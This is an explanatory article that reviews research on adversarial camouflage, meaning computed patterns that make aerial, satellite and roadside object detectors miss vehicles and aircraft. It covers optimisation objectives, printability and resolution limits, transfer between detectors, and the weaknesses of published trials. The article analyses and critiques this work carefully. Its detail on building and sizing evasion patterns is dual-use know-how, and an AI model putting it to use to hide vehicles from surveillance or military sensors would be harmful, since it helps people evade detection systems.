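# Adversarial camouflage against aerial, satellite and vehicle detection

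## What adversarial camouflage is and how its effect is measured

Adversarial camouflage is a pattern on the surface of a vehicle, aircraft or building, computed so that an object detector fails to detect that object. An object detector is a program that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "plane", and a confidence score. A person looking at the same image can usually still recognize the object. Since about 2018, researchers have tried the method on cars, trucks and aircraft, mostly in software and only occasionally outdoors.

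In one outdoor attempt in August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional who runs the noRecognition project, and the car-video company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his computed patterns. They drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock Safety, whose systems log the number plate, make and colour of passing vehicles. TechSpot explained that the car still appears in the footage and only the software behind the camera is supposed to miss it. Carscoops (2026) reported that the Yaris scored above 90% without a wrap and that, according to Swearingen, the camera saves no photo for scores below 75%. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still caught the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too. The Carscoops writer remarked that the car would be very conspicuous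 to people.

The August demonstration provides thin evidence. According to Centrum.cz's Czech account, *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the public record then consisted of one test at one camera, with no raw logs or independent audit. Even with full logs, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how the score is calculated, what the 75% threshold does, and what else changed when the windows disappeared.

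### From an image to boxes and scores

A detector receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Its neural network passes this grid through many layers of filters. Early layers respond to edges and colour contrasts, and later layers respond to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a wing. The strength of each response depends on the network's weights, which are adjusted during training on thousands of images where people have drawn the correct boxes around objects.

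The network outputs many candidate boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a probability for every class. Older versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors that much of this literature attacks, add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object. YOLO does everything in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain something and then classify them. Both designs produce far too many boxes, often several on the same car, so the results are filtered in two steps. A confidence threshold discards boxes that score below a set value. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box in each group that overlaps heavily and deletes the others.

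Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. A low one lets in false alarms, and a high one misses real objects. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted small patches onto jet fighters in overhead images and set the threshold at 0.4. Jets with a patch of random noise scored between 0.45 and 0.78, except for one that scored 0.23 and was missed. Jets with the computed patch scored between 0.01 and 0.04, except for one at 0.14, so the detector missed them all. At a threshold of 0.1 it would find the jet that scored 0.14, but it would also report every false alarm that scores above 0.1.

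A full-size trial also shows that an attack's success depends on the detection threshold. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a computed pattern and used a threshold of 0.25. One of the attacks they list as failed lowered the car's score from 0.90 to 0.74. It would have counted as a success under the 75% rule that Swearingen reports for the Flock camera. The comparison is loose because scores from different detectors do not share a common scale, but a claim that a detector missed the car is incomplete without the threshold.

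### Average precision, attack success rate and controls

To count hits and misses, researchers usually judge each predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box measures 100 by 50 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Most papers accept a box at 0.5 or above, so this one would pass, but it would count as an error at a stricter cut-off of 0.75.

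Precision is then the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. As the confidence threshold is lowered, recall rises and precision tends to fall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, from 0 to 1, though papers often give it as a percentage. "AP50" means AP with the IoU cut-off at 0.5. The attack success rate is the share of objects detected without the pattern that the detector misses with the pattern, at one fixed confidence threshold.

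The two measures can differ widely for the same pattern. In an invented example, ten cars all score above 0.8 without a pattern, and the detector also reports one false alarm, on a shed, at 0.15. With the pattern, two cars score 0.6, seven score between 0.3 and 0.45, and one drops to 0.05.

| Invented example | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found at threshold 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
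| Attack success rate at threshold 0.5 | | 80% |
| Cars found at threshold 0.25 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Attack success rate at threshold 0.25 | | 10% |
| AP over all boxes | 1.00 | 0.99 |

AP hardly changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Nine cars still rank above the shed. The tenth ranks just below it, where 10 of 11 boxes are correct and precision is 0.91, so AP is (9 × 1 + 0.91) / 10, or 0.99. If the evaluator had discarded all boxes scoring below 0.5 before drawing the curve, AP would have been 0.20. Papers do not always make clear whether they applied such a cutoff.

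AP50 and miss rate also diverge in real results. Di and colleagues found that the AP50 of the detector YOLOv5 on the wrapped Peugeot fell only from 98.8% to 94.1%, while its miss rate rose from 3.9% to 17%. Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell further, from 97.4% to 92.0%, yet its miss rate dropped from 13.6% to 10.4%. AP also drops when a detector adds wrong boxes or ranks them too high, and neither error means it missed a car. The miss rate at the threshold actually in use therefore measures more directly whether a vehicle goes unreported.

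None of these measures separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. A tarpaulin over half a plane would also lower the score. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the patch with a non-adversarial control of the same size in the same place. Adhikari and colleagues used random noise as the control. AP started at 100% because they treated the detector's output on the untouched images as the truth. Their large patch, a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the plane's bounding box, lowered AP to 5.6%, but noise of the same size lowered it to 52.3%. Their small patch, half as wide and half as high as the large one, lowered AP to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for noise. The large patch produced the lower AP, but the small patch had the larger effect relative to its control, 56 points compared with 47.

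*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) tested stickers on real cars using heat-sensing cameras. Computed stickers had an attack success rate of 91.49%, compared with 6.21% for random stickers and 0.66% for no stickers. This "success rate" is probably closer to a plain miss rate, because the rate for cars with no stickers would be zero if the paper had counted only cars that the detector had found beforehand.

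The Yaris trial had no such control. Between the failed run and the successful one, the team both added pattern and hid the windows, so a plain grey film over body and glass might have worked as well. The Peugeot trial has a milder version of this problem. Di and colleagues compared the wrapped car with the bare car about a week earlier, but had no wrap in random colours for comparison.

### Ordinary camouflage, computed patterns and odd paint

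Ordinary camouflage deceives the eye by making a surface resemble what lies behind it or by hiding the outline under a net. It can be designed without knowledge of any software. It may also defeat a detector, because an object that scarcely differs from the ground is hard to detect. Adhikari and colleagues note that it works less well for large objects, since covering a plane or a building with a net takes time and often leaves the outline visible.

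To make adversarial camouflage, someone runs a search for a pattern that lowers a detector's score, then paints or prints the result. The pattern is often garish.

Paint that merely looks strange can also make a detector fail if its training images contained nothing similar, but nobody computed the pattern to cause that failure, and it may not occur. In the example images in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a detector still labels as "car" both a prototype in the swirling wrap that manufacturers use on test drives and a car covered in anime graphics, but it labels a car in an adversarial pattern "bird". Dazzle paint on a truck, bold stripes that break up its shape, is also just strange paint unless someone computed the stripes against a detector. The random control also tests whether unfamiliarity explains a result, because random stickers are just as unfamiliar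 to the detector as computed ones. If the random stickers have almost no effect, as in the infrared test, unfamiliarity cannot explain the result.

If unusual paint confuses a detector, its operator can fix the problem by adding photographs of the paint to the training set. Adversarial patterns also become less effective once a detector has trained on them, which is why Swearingen keeps his strongest ones private, according to TechSpot. But an attacker can then search for new patterns that fool the retrained model.

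A single pattern can belong to two of these kinds at once. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles a vehicle to suit its surroundings and lowers the detector's score in the same process. Xie and colleagues start with a background-matching pattern and then alter it against a model.

The search for a pattern is run against a detector, so much depends on which detector the attacker has. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the model's structure, weights and training data. The attacker can then calculate which change of colour at each point of the pattern lowers the score. A transfer attack uses the finished pattern against a model it was not computed for. Surveys define "grey-box" differently. Wei and colleagues use it for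 an attacker who knows the structure but not the weights, whereas Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, use it for transfer attacks.

Most published work combines the two. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) uses a typical threat model in its study of driving systems that merge images from several cameras into one map seen from above. The attacker computes the texture in a simulator with full access to a model, then prints it and puts it on a car, and never touches the victim's training data, weights or sensors. In the harder version, the attacker knows only that the victim's system builds such a map.

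Anyone who wants to hide from a stranger's camera has to rely on a pattern transferring to a detector it wasn't designed against, and transfer is uneven. TechSpot reported Swearingen's claim that his system had produced patterns against all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, but according to Centrum.cz, his project acknowledges that no single pattern beats all of them. The Peugeot's pattern, found by searching against the older YOLOv3, raised the miss rate of YOLOv5 by 13 percentage points, of YOLOv8 by 6 and of YOLO11 by 3. Di and colleagues give no figure for YOLOv3 on the real car, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the change of detector and how much from the print, the light and the different shape of the car.

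### Where the idea came from and who pursues it

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changing the pixels of an image file too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel the image. In 2017 Brown and colleagues made a conspicuous printable patch that changed a classifier's label for a picture when laid beside any object. Detectors proved harder to fool than classifiers, which return one label for a whole image, because a detector generates many boxes for one object and an attacker has to suppress all of them. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) recounts that the early physical attacks on classifiers failed against detectors until researchers changed the objective that the attacks were optimised to minimise. By 2019 Thys and colleagues had a patch that hid a person from a detector when the person held it in front of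 their body.

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues extended adversarial camouflage to vehicles in *CAMOU* (2018). Their simulator could render a painted car, but they could not use it to calculate how each colour affected the detector's score. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together, alternating between training it and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. In 2020 Adhikari and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities, used adversarial patches to hide objects in aerial images. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this. They did not test a printed patch on a real plane.

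They tried this because armies expect to have too much drone footage for people to watch, so software picks out the frames that seem to hold something and an operator checks those. The operator never sees a plane that the software misses, however obvious it would have been to him. Flock's camera poses a similar problem for Swearingen, who wants to let people opt out of tracking. In driving, researchers worry instead about detectors being fooled. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) counts vehicle detection among the tasks that such attacks put at risk. The impact statement of *RAUCA* (2024), a paper on whole-vehicle patterns, proposes using the patterns to test detectors before release and to train more robust ones.

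### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculation can show that a detail much finer than the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one image pixel covers, will not reach the detector, but it cannot establish that a pattern coarse enough to survive will work. Digital compositing, which pastes a patch into existing photographs, allows hundreds of trials with exact controls but leaves out the effects of ink, glare and the camera on the patch. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs with realistic lighting and geometry, found that success in simpler digital simulations did not predict success in practice.

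Simulation adds a three-dimensional vehicle that can be seen from any viewpoint. In *TACO* (2024), a pattern on a simulated truck reduced YOLOv8's AP50 to 0.0099, though this result applies to trucks drawn by one rendering program. Scale models allow tests with real printing and real cameras at low cost, but a toy car on a table doesn't reproduce the distance or air in an aerial photograph, and results can be erratic. When Di and colleagues tested their pattern on a model car, YOLOv5 missed the car less often with the pattern (20% of the time) than without it (32%). Full-size trials are closest to real use, but they are expensive, so they tend to involve one or two vehicles, a few days of weather and weak controls.

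Thermal tests measure how a vehicle appears in heat images, where a print's colour matters little and how strongly the surface gives off heat matters a lot, and their results do not carry over to ordinary cameras. Tests of whether people notice camouflage usually ask them to rate it. Xie and colleagues had 20 volunteers rate how natural camouflaged cars looked. These ratings rank the patterns by oddness but don't establish whether a passer-by, or an analyst with a thousand images to review, would have noticed one. Studies across sensors can show that a vehicle hidden from a camera is still visible to radar or a thermal imager, but not whether the system overhead carries that second sensor.

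Battlefield photographs can show that a truck was painted, but not whether a detector was used against it or how well that detector worked, and detector logs do not become public. Military researchers could test patterns against the detectors that armies use, and could compare the cost of a pattern with that of a decoy, but armies have good reason to keep the best results secret.

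## The optimisation problem and the limits set by image resolution

To search for a pattern, a computer needs a single number to push down. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built that number from three parts, and several aerial studies have kept their recipe. In general form, the search chooses the pattern P that minimises

average over x and t of S(x, t(P)) + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P)

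Here x is a photograph containing the target, and t is a random change of viewpoint, distance or lighting. S is the detector's score for the target when the altered pattern t(P) is on it. NPS, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. TV, the total variation, grows when neighbouring cells of the pattern differ sharply. Researchers call these cells texels to distinguish them from the camera image's pixels. The weights α and β set how much the two penalties count, and researchers choose them by trial.

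The search starts from random colours. At each step the program pastes the current pattern onto the targets in a few photographs, runs the detector, and works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each texel would alter the total. It then shifts every texel slightly in the direction that lowers the total and repeats the process with new photographs. The detector's weights stay fixed.

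### Which score to push down

Thys and colleagues compared three choices of the score S to minimise for a patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv2. YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people when they minimised the objectness score, 39% when they minimised the product of objectness and class probability, and 78% when they minimised class probability alone, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. Minimising class probability alone works poorly because the detector's confidence can shift to another class. One of their patches came to look like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class outscored "person". *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which deals with hiding aircraft, leaves out the class score for the same reason.

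An image yields many boxes, so the researcher also has to choose which objectness scores to minimise. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimise the highest score in each image, as Thys and colleagues did. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* minimises the mean over the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression. Minimising the maximum targets only the most confident box, which is the last to disappear, but in a photograph of a full car park it ignores every other car at that step. Minimising the mean spreads the effort across the boxes, but wastes some of it on those that already score too low to matter.

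In a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested patches optimised to raise the detector's entire training error rather than to hide particular objects. This error combines mistakes about class, box position and whether an object is present. The patches in the study, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, mostly attracted false boxes to themselves and only sometimes suppressed real objects nearby. The team noted that fixing such a patch to a vehicle to hide it would make little sense, since it would replace one detection with several. RAND's pessimism about camouflage rests partly on patches of this type.

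### Averaging over views

A pattern computed for one photograph usually fails in the next, because the camera has moved or the light has changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by minimising the average loss over a range of conditions, a method they named expectation over transformation. The program can't calculate that average exactly, so at each step it uses the mean over a few random conditions as an estimate. Over thousands of steps, the errors in these estimates largely cancel.

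Athalye and colleagues used both flat pictures and three-dimensional objects to fool image classifiers. For the objects, they drew 40 views at a time with random distances, rotations and lighting, and reused up to 80% of them at the next step because rendering was slow. They also added random errors in print colour. A 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two. A baseball designed to look like an espresso to the classifier was classified as one 59 times. Later work on whole vehicles also renders the pattern during the search.

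Averaging over conditions makes a patch less effective. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance, but a flat patch with free choice of colour can't be changed any further. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the loss in simulated aerial images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel and draws no boxes. They computed a separate patch for each of 24 images, with no limits on colour. All 24 patches succeeded, and overall they erased 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch for all vehicles and views succeeded on 58% of the same images and erased only 6.5% of those pixels. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because a similar patch did hardly better on its own training images than on new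 ones. Pictures of a vehicle disappearing under a patch are therefore weak evidence of its effectiveness unless the same patch also works on other images.

Adding more variety to the search does not reliably help. Woo and Lee simulated weather during the search, and their patch did not improve. Hartnett and colleagues found that resizing a finished patch, or the image around it, to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely, even without printing. They then trained with random resizing, between half and double size in the one case they specify, and got no better results. One such patch is a weak test of the method, but it does show that the formula guarantees only the best average the search can find, which may still be poor.

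### Colours and fine noise

The non-printability score is the sum of the distances between each texel's colour and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Total variation is the sum of the differences between each texel and its neighbours to the right and below. The optimisation penalises total variation because a camera cannot record abrupt changes between neighbouring texels, so a pattern that works through speckle loses its effect once photographed. Woo and Lee weight the non-printability score at 0.01 and total variation at 2.5, values they took from earlier work. They preferred 2.5 partly because the patch then looked less unnatural. Adhikari and colleagues added a penalty on colourfulness to make their aircraft patch less conspicuous.

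Most studies take the list of printable colours from earlier papers without checking it against a printer. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the result about 46% less saturated than specified. They then restricted the search to colours the printer had actually produced. This unexpectedly strengthened the attack on three of six segmentation models and slightly weakened it on two of four detectors, and they could not explain why. RAND's team only clipped colour values to the range that an image file allows, which does not ensure that the colours print accurately.

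### How much of the pattern reaches the camera

The penalties discourage fine detail, but the camera sets a harder limit. Suppose a patch has R texels across a side of s metres. Each texel is then s/R metres wide. If one image pixel covers g metres of ground, the number of texels that fall across one pixel is g divided by s/R, or

texels per pixel = Rg/s

The camera blends all the texels that fall within one pixel into a single colour. Shrestha and colleagues give an example with a texture of R = 256 texels per side, a panel of side s = 2.0 m and a ground sampling distance of g = 0.056 m. Each pixel then covers Rg/s = 7.17 texels in each direction, or about 51 texels in total. The whole panel is s/g, or about 36, pixels wide.

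That last figure does not depend on R. Doubling the number of texels adds detail to the print but not to the image, so only a larger panel or a closer or better camera helps. A regular pattern of light and dark also needs at least two pixels per repeat, one for each shade, or the camera records it as grey or as false, broader stripes. The table applies this to the same panel at three ground sample distances, two of which match well-known training sets (0.15 m for aircraft photographs of cars and 0.3 m for satellite images).

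| 2 m panel, 256 × 256 texels | 0.056 m per pixel | 0.15 m per pixel | 0.3 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texels across one pixel | 7.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Pixels across the panel | 36 | 13 | 7 |
| Narrowest repeat the camera can record | 0.11 m | 0.30 m | 0.60 m |
| Such repeats across the panel | 18 | 7 | 3 |

At satellite resolution the designer has about 44 blocks of colour to work with, out of 65,536 texels. The usable detail is lower still in practice, because lens blur, haze and image compression also remove some of it. Seen from 70 degrees off the vertical, a flat roof panel appears about a third as deep, so the 36 pixels shrink to 12 in one direction, and the extra distance reduces the number further.

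Shrestha and colleagues build the resolution limit into the search by blurring the pattern to match the camera before each test, which forces the optimiser to use coarse shapes that may survive the blur. A pixel in their simulated camera covers 0.056 m at a height of about 40 m. Seen from almost directly overhead, the printable version of their patch fooled the segmentation model in 69% of images from 19 to 30 m and in 4% from 50 to 63 m. At the greater heights the panel still spans 23 to 28 pixels, over three times as many as in a satellite image, so an attack can lose most of its effect long before the pattern becomes too small to make out. The result is hard to apply to detectors, though, because the detector they also optimised the patch against barely reacted to it at any distance.

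The formula does not determine how many pixels the panel needs to be effective. The vehicle shrinks in the image along with the panel. A car 4.5 m long covers 15 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, and a detector that has to recognise it from so few pixels may also miss it after a small change. Only tests on overhead images can show whether this happens.

### The football-field estimate

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues wrote that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields to fool a sensor at long range. They inferred that only fixed or nearly fixed targets could use the method, and that a moving vehicle could not carry a suitable patch on its roof. They compared a sensor 250 km away with their own trial, in which a drone filmed a Jeep from at most about 0.4 km.

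The paper gives no calculation for the estimate, and simple scaling does not produce it. With the same lens, a sensor 625 times farther away would need a patch 625 times wider, so the 1.2 m print would have to be about 760 m wide. But nobody uses a small drone's lens to watch from 250 km. A lens 30 cm across can separate points about 0.56 m apart at that distance. At this resolution, an American football field, about 110 by 49 m, covers roughly 200 by 90 pixels.

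That estimate is close to the size of the patches RAND had computed, which were 160 or 320 pixels across. Hartnett and colleagues calculated that in a satellite image at 0.3 m per pixel, a 160-pixel patch would cover 48 by 48 m, or 2,304 square metres, a little under half a football field. A 320-pixel patch would cover 96 by 96 m, or nearly two fields. The estimate therefore makes sense if a patch must fill as many pixels in the real image as it did in the digital one. RAND's printed patches were about 40 times too narrow to meet that condition, which partly explains why they failed.

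It is much less clear whether the rule holds for every patch. Shrestha and colleagues' decal did well in simulation when it spanned 47 to 75 pixels. If that many pixels were enough in satellite images with a resolution of 0.3 m per pixel, a patch would be 14 to 22 m wide, the size of a large roof. The football-field estimate therefore looks several times too large in each dimension, but the conclusion about cars still holds, because a 14 m patch does not fit on a car either. A patch that only has to hide the vehicle underneath it might need fewer pixels. RAND's patches are a poor guide to that case because they produced false boxes across a scene.

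The resolution limit does not apply to low-flying drones. A 2 m roof panel spans 36 pixels in a modest camera's image from 40 m up, and 71 pixels from 20 m. The difficulty for the attacker is that the panel grows sixfold in the image as a drone descends from 120 m to 20 m, and the pattern has to work at every size on the way. Zhang and colleagues stress that the attacker controls neither the height nor the angle. They also suggest that the defender run detectors on several resized copies of each image, in the hope that the pattern fails on at least one. Resizing exploits patches that work at only one scale, so it would probably achieve less against a pattern that already works across a wide range of sizes.

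### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a nearly perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If the pattern works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the vehicle is detected 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 times a second, or once every 3.3 seconds. They think that is enough for good software to follow the vehicle. At 50 km/h, it would move about 46 m between detections.

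The arithmetic correctly gives an average of 0.3 detections a second, but a note to the report also assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is not true of video. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same view in almost the same light, so if the pattern fails in one, it will probably fail in the next. This correlation doesn't change the average, but it means detections tend to come in clusters.

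In a hypothetical case, the camouflage fails for about one second (30 frames) at a time, and a failure begins on average every 100 seconds, so the detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames. If detections occurred at the same rate but independently in each frame, the vehicle would have a 5% chance of going undetected for ten seconds of video and practically no chance of going undetected for a minute. With one-second bursts, the chances are about 90% for ten seconds and 54% for a minute.

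Clustering can also work against the vehicle, because many systems suppress false alarms by reporting an object only if it is detected in several frames close together. If the rule were three detections in any ten frames, independent errors would satisfy it in only about one stretch of ten frames in 9,000, and the operator might never be alerted to the vehicle. Each one-second burst would satisfy the rule at once. The value of a 99% pattern therefore depends on the alert rule, which the attacker seldom knows.

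The objective tends to produce such bursts because it averages over views. A pattern that fails occasionally from every direction can score the same as one that always fails from a single direction. A drone circling a vehicle with the second pattern will detect it once per lap, for as long as the drone stays in that sector. The attacker could optimise for the worst view instead of the average, though this would probably weaken the pattern from other directions.

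The interval between detections also depends on the sensor. If the software examines five frames a second, 99% success means one detection every 20 seconds on average. If a satellite takes one photograph per pass, the detector gets one attempt, and the vehicle has a 1% chance of being detected on each pass. RAND's two estimates therefore apply to different sensors. A vehicle-sized pattern is hardest to make work against a distant satellite, but the satellite also gets the fewest attempts.

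## Patches pasted digitally onto aerial and satellite images

The cheapest way to test whether a patch a few pixels wide can hide a vehicle is to edit the patch into existing photographs. Researchers have tested aircraft patches mostly this way, since few of them can cover a parked jet and photograph it from above.

### How a pasted test works

The tests start from overhead photographs in which people have drawn a box around every plane or car. Several studies use DOTA, a public set of about 2,800 Google Earth and satellite images containing 188,282 labelled objects. Some of these images are 4,000 pixels wide, so Adhikari and colleagues cut them into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They used 2,200 tiles containing planes to compute their patches and another 850 to test the patches.

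The program works out the size and position of each patch from the box around the target. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, by Jiawei Lian and colleagues in Xi'an, the patch sits at the centre of the box and its side in pixels is √(r × w × h), where w and h are the width and height of the box and r is the share of the box that the patch should cover. With r at 0.04 and a box of 100 by 64 pixels, the side is 16 pixels. The program then rotates the patch to a random angle, adds noise, varies its brightness and writes it over the image. The researchers run the detector with and without the patch and compare the boxes it predicts.

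Like Adhikari and colleagues, the Xi'an team uses the detector's boxes on the original images as ground truth, so a plane that the detector already missed does not count as a success for the patch. The team also tested with a confidence threshold of 0.4, which suggests that boxes below it were left out of the precision-recall curve. If so, the benchmark's AP behaves much like the share of planes still detected at that threshold.

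### Small patches on parked planes

In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues attacked the YOLOv2 detector with patches that each took about 30 hours to find on one graphics card. A large patch covering 4% of the plane's bounding box lowered average precision (AP) to 5.6%, and a small one covering 1% lowered it to 37.8%. An operator who accepted one false alarm in every five detections would have found none of the planes with the large patch.

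Planes park at any angle, so the program rotated the patch through a full circle during the search. The finished patterns are mostly rings, which look the same at any rotation. One pattern served for every type of plane in the set.

Other arrangements did worse. Two patches, each 7.5% as wide and as high as the box, covered about as much of the plane as the single small patch but hid it no better. The version with a penalty on colourfulness lost most of its effect, so strong colours seem to matter, at least against this detector. A design also loses much of its effect when applied at a different scale from the one it was computed for. The large design, shrunk to the size of the small patch, left AP 23.6 points below the noise control, compared with 56 points for the pattern computed at that size.

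At 0.3 m per pixel, a fighter 15 m long spans 50 pixels, so the small patch would be about 5 pixels across and the large one about 10. RAND's patches spanned 160 pixels or more. If the AP figures hold for planes that small in the image, a patch that only has to hide the object beneath it can be far smaller than RAND assumed. However, Adhikari and colleagues do not break down their results by the size of the plane in the image, and large planes in sharp images may account for much of the effect.

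### Transfer between ten detectors

YOLOv2 was already old in 2020 and has turned out to be unusually easy to fool. The Xi'an benchmark computed a patch against each of ten detectors and then tested every patch on all ten. The detectors are YOLOv2, YOLOv3, five sizes of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, a single-pass detector called SSD, and a detector built on the Swin Transformer. The Swin Transformer uses attention, which weighs the relations between regions of an image, while the other nine rely on filters that each cover a small area. All ten were trained on DOTA, and the patches were computed on RSOD, a smaller dataset whose aircraft stand well apart.

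The table shows AP, in per cent, for six of the ten detectors. The columns for transferred patches give the median over the nine patches computed against the other detectors.

| Detector tested | Noise on the plane | Own patch on the plane | Transferred patches on the plane | Own patch beside the plane | Transferred patches beside the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 54.8 |
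| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 62.7 | 67.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 53.7 | 30.3 | 41.2 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 48.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 63.1 |

The benchmark's abstract reports drops in AP of up to 87.86% for a patch made for the detector under attack and up to 85.48% for one transferred from another detector. Both figures are percentage-point differences from the noise control, and both are for YOLOv2. Against the other nine detectors, a detector's own patch lowered AP by 11 to 51 points more than noise did. The Swin detector lost 15 points to its own patch and typically about 5 to a transferred one, so a patch on the plane hardly affected it unless the attacker had the model.

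Transfer looks better among the YOLO models, partly because five of the ten are versions of YOLOv5, which share a structure and yield similar-looking patches. An attacker who knows that the detector is some version of YOLOv5 can expect a patch to work better than one who knows nothing about the detector.

Patches also transfer unevenly between detectors. The patch computed against the Swin detector lowered Faster R-CNN to 29.6%, slightly further than the patch computed against Faster R-CNN itself. The Faster R-CNN patch left the Swin detector at 80.1%. Lian and colleagues concluded that the result depends mainly on how robust the attacked detector is, and the table broadly supports this.

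Some of the variation probably comes from the search rather than the detectors. The patch computed against YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5, left that model's AP at 83.9%, and seven of the nine patches from other models lowered it further. The same patch left YOLOv2 at 63.9%, but a version with 150 texels per side instead of 50 took YOLOv2 down to 20.6%. Finer texels shouldn't matter that much on a target this small, so one search more likely went badly. One patch for each setting isn't enough to tell a robust detector from an unlucky run.

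An attacker can also compute one patch against several detectors at once. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026) do this in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, noting that patches made for a single model transfer poorly to unseen detectors on the road as well. They adjust how much each model counts, so that the search favours weaknesses the models share. Adhikari and colleagues had suggested the same for aircraft. The benchmark's transfer figures therefore probably underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve with pasted patches.

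Newer aerial studies only partly cover current detectors. Woo and Lee attacked only YOLOv3 in 2026, which they list as a limitation of their study. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way of training aerial detectors to withstand patches, uses YOLOv3 and the more recent YOLOv11. Shrestha and colleagues included several transformers and CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary model that looks for whatever class a text prompt names, so the same patch can be tested against "car" and "truck" without any retraining. However, CLIPSeg labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, and the team's decal hardly affected box detectors more than a control of the same size did.

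### Patterns beside the vehicle

Detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, so a pattern on the ground next to a plane might hide the plane without anyone having to paint or cover it. Adhikari and colleagues tested this with the large patch, but it had little effect. AP fell to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise in the same place.

In the Xi'an benchmark, patches beside the plane were weaker than patches on the plane against YOLOv2, but stronger against YOLOv5x and the Swin detector, where they also transferred better. The benchmark has no noise control for patches beside the plane because they don't cover any of it.

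Woo and Lee's tests on cars show that this reasoning is unreliable. They pasted patches into photographs of a street taken from about 40 m up, in three arrangements: one patch on the roof, three strips around the car, and strips along its two sides. Each arrangement had a control with random colours. They measured AP and the average relative fall in the objectness score. Without patches, AP was 56.2%.

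| Arrangement | AP with random colours | AP with computed pattern | Fall in objectness, random colours | Fall in objectness, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29% | 73% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 21% | 86% |
| Strips on two sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 16% | 67% |

Random strips that covered none of the car's roof still cut AP by about half. Some of the effect that the benchmark reports for patterns beside aircraft may therefore come from placing any strange object there, though a plane is larger than a car and has a more distinctive outline. Adhikari and colleagues' noise patch beside the plane had almost no effect, which suggests that a strange object alone affects detection less for aircraft than for cars.

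Woo and Lee concluded that the optimised patterns, rather than simple covering, mainly caused the drop. This is right for objectness but not for AP with patches on the roof, where random colours account for 36 of the 50 points lost. By this measure, the evidence for the optimised patterns is strongest for the strips on two sides, which lowered AP by 29 points more than their control did.

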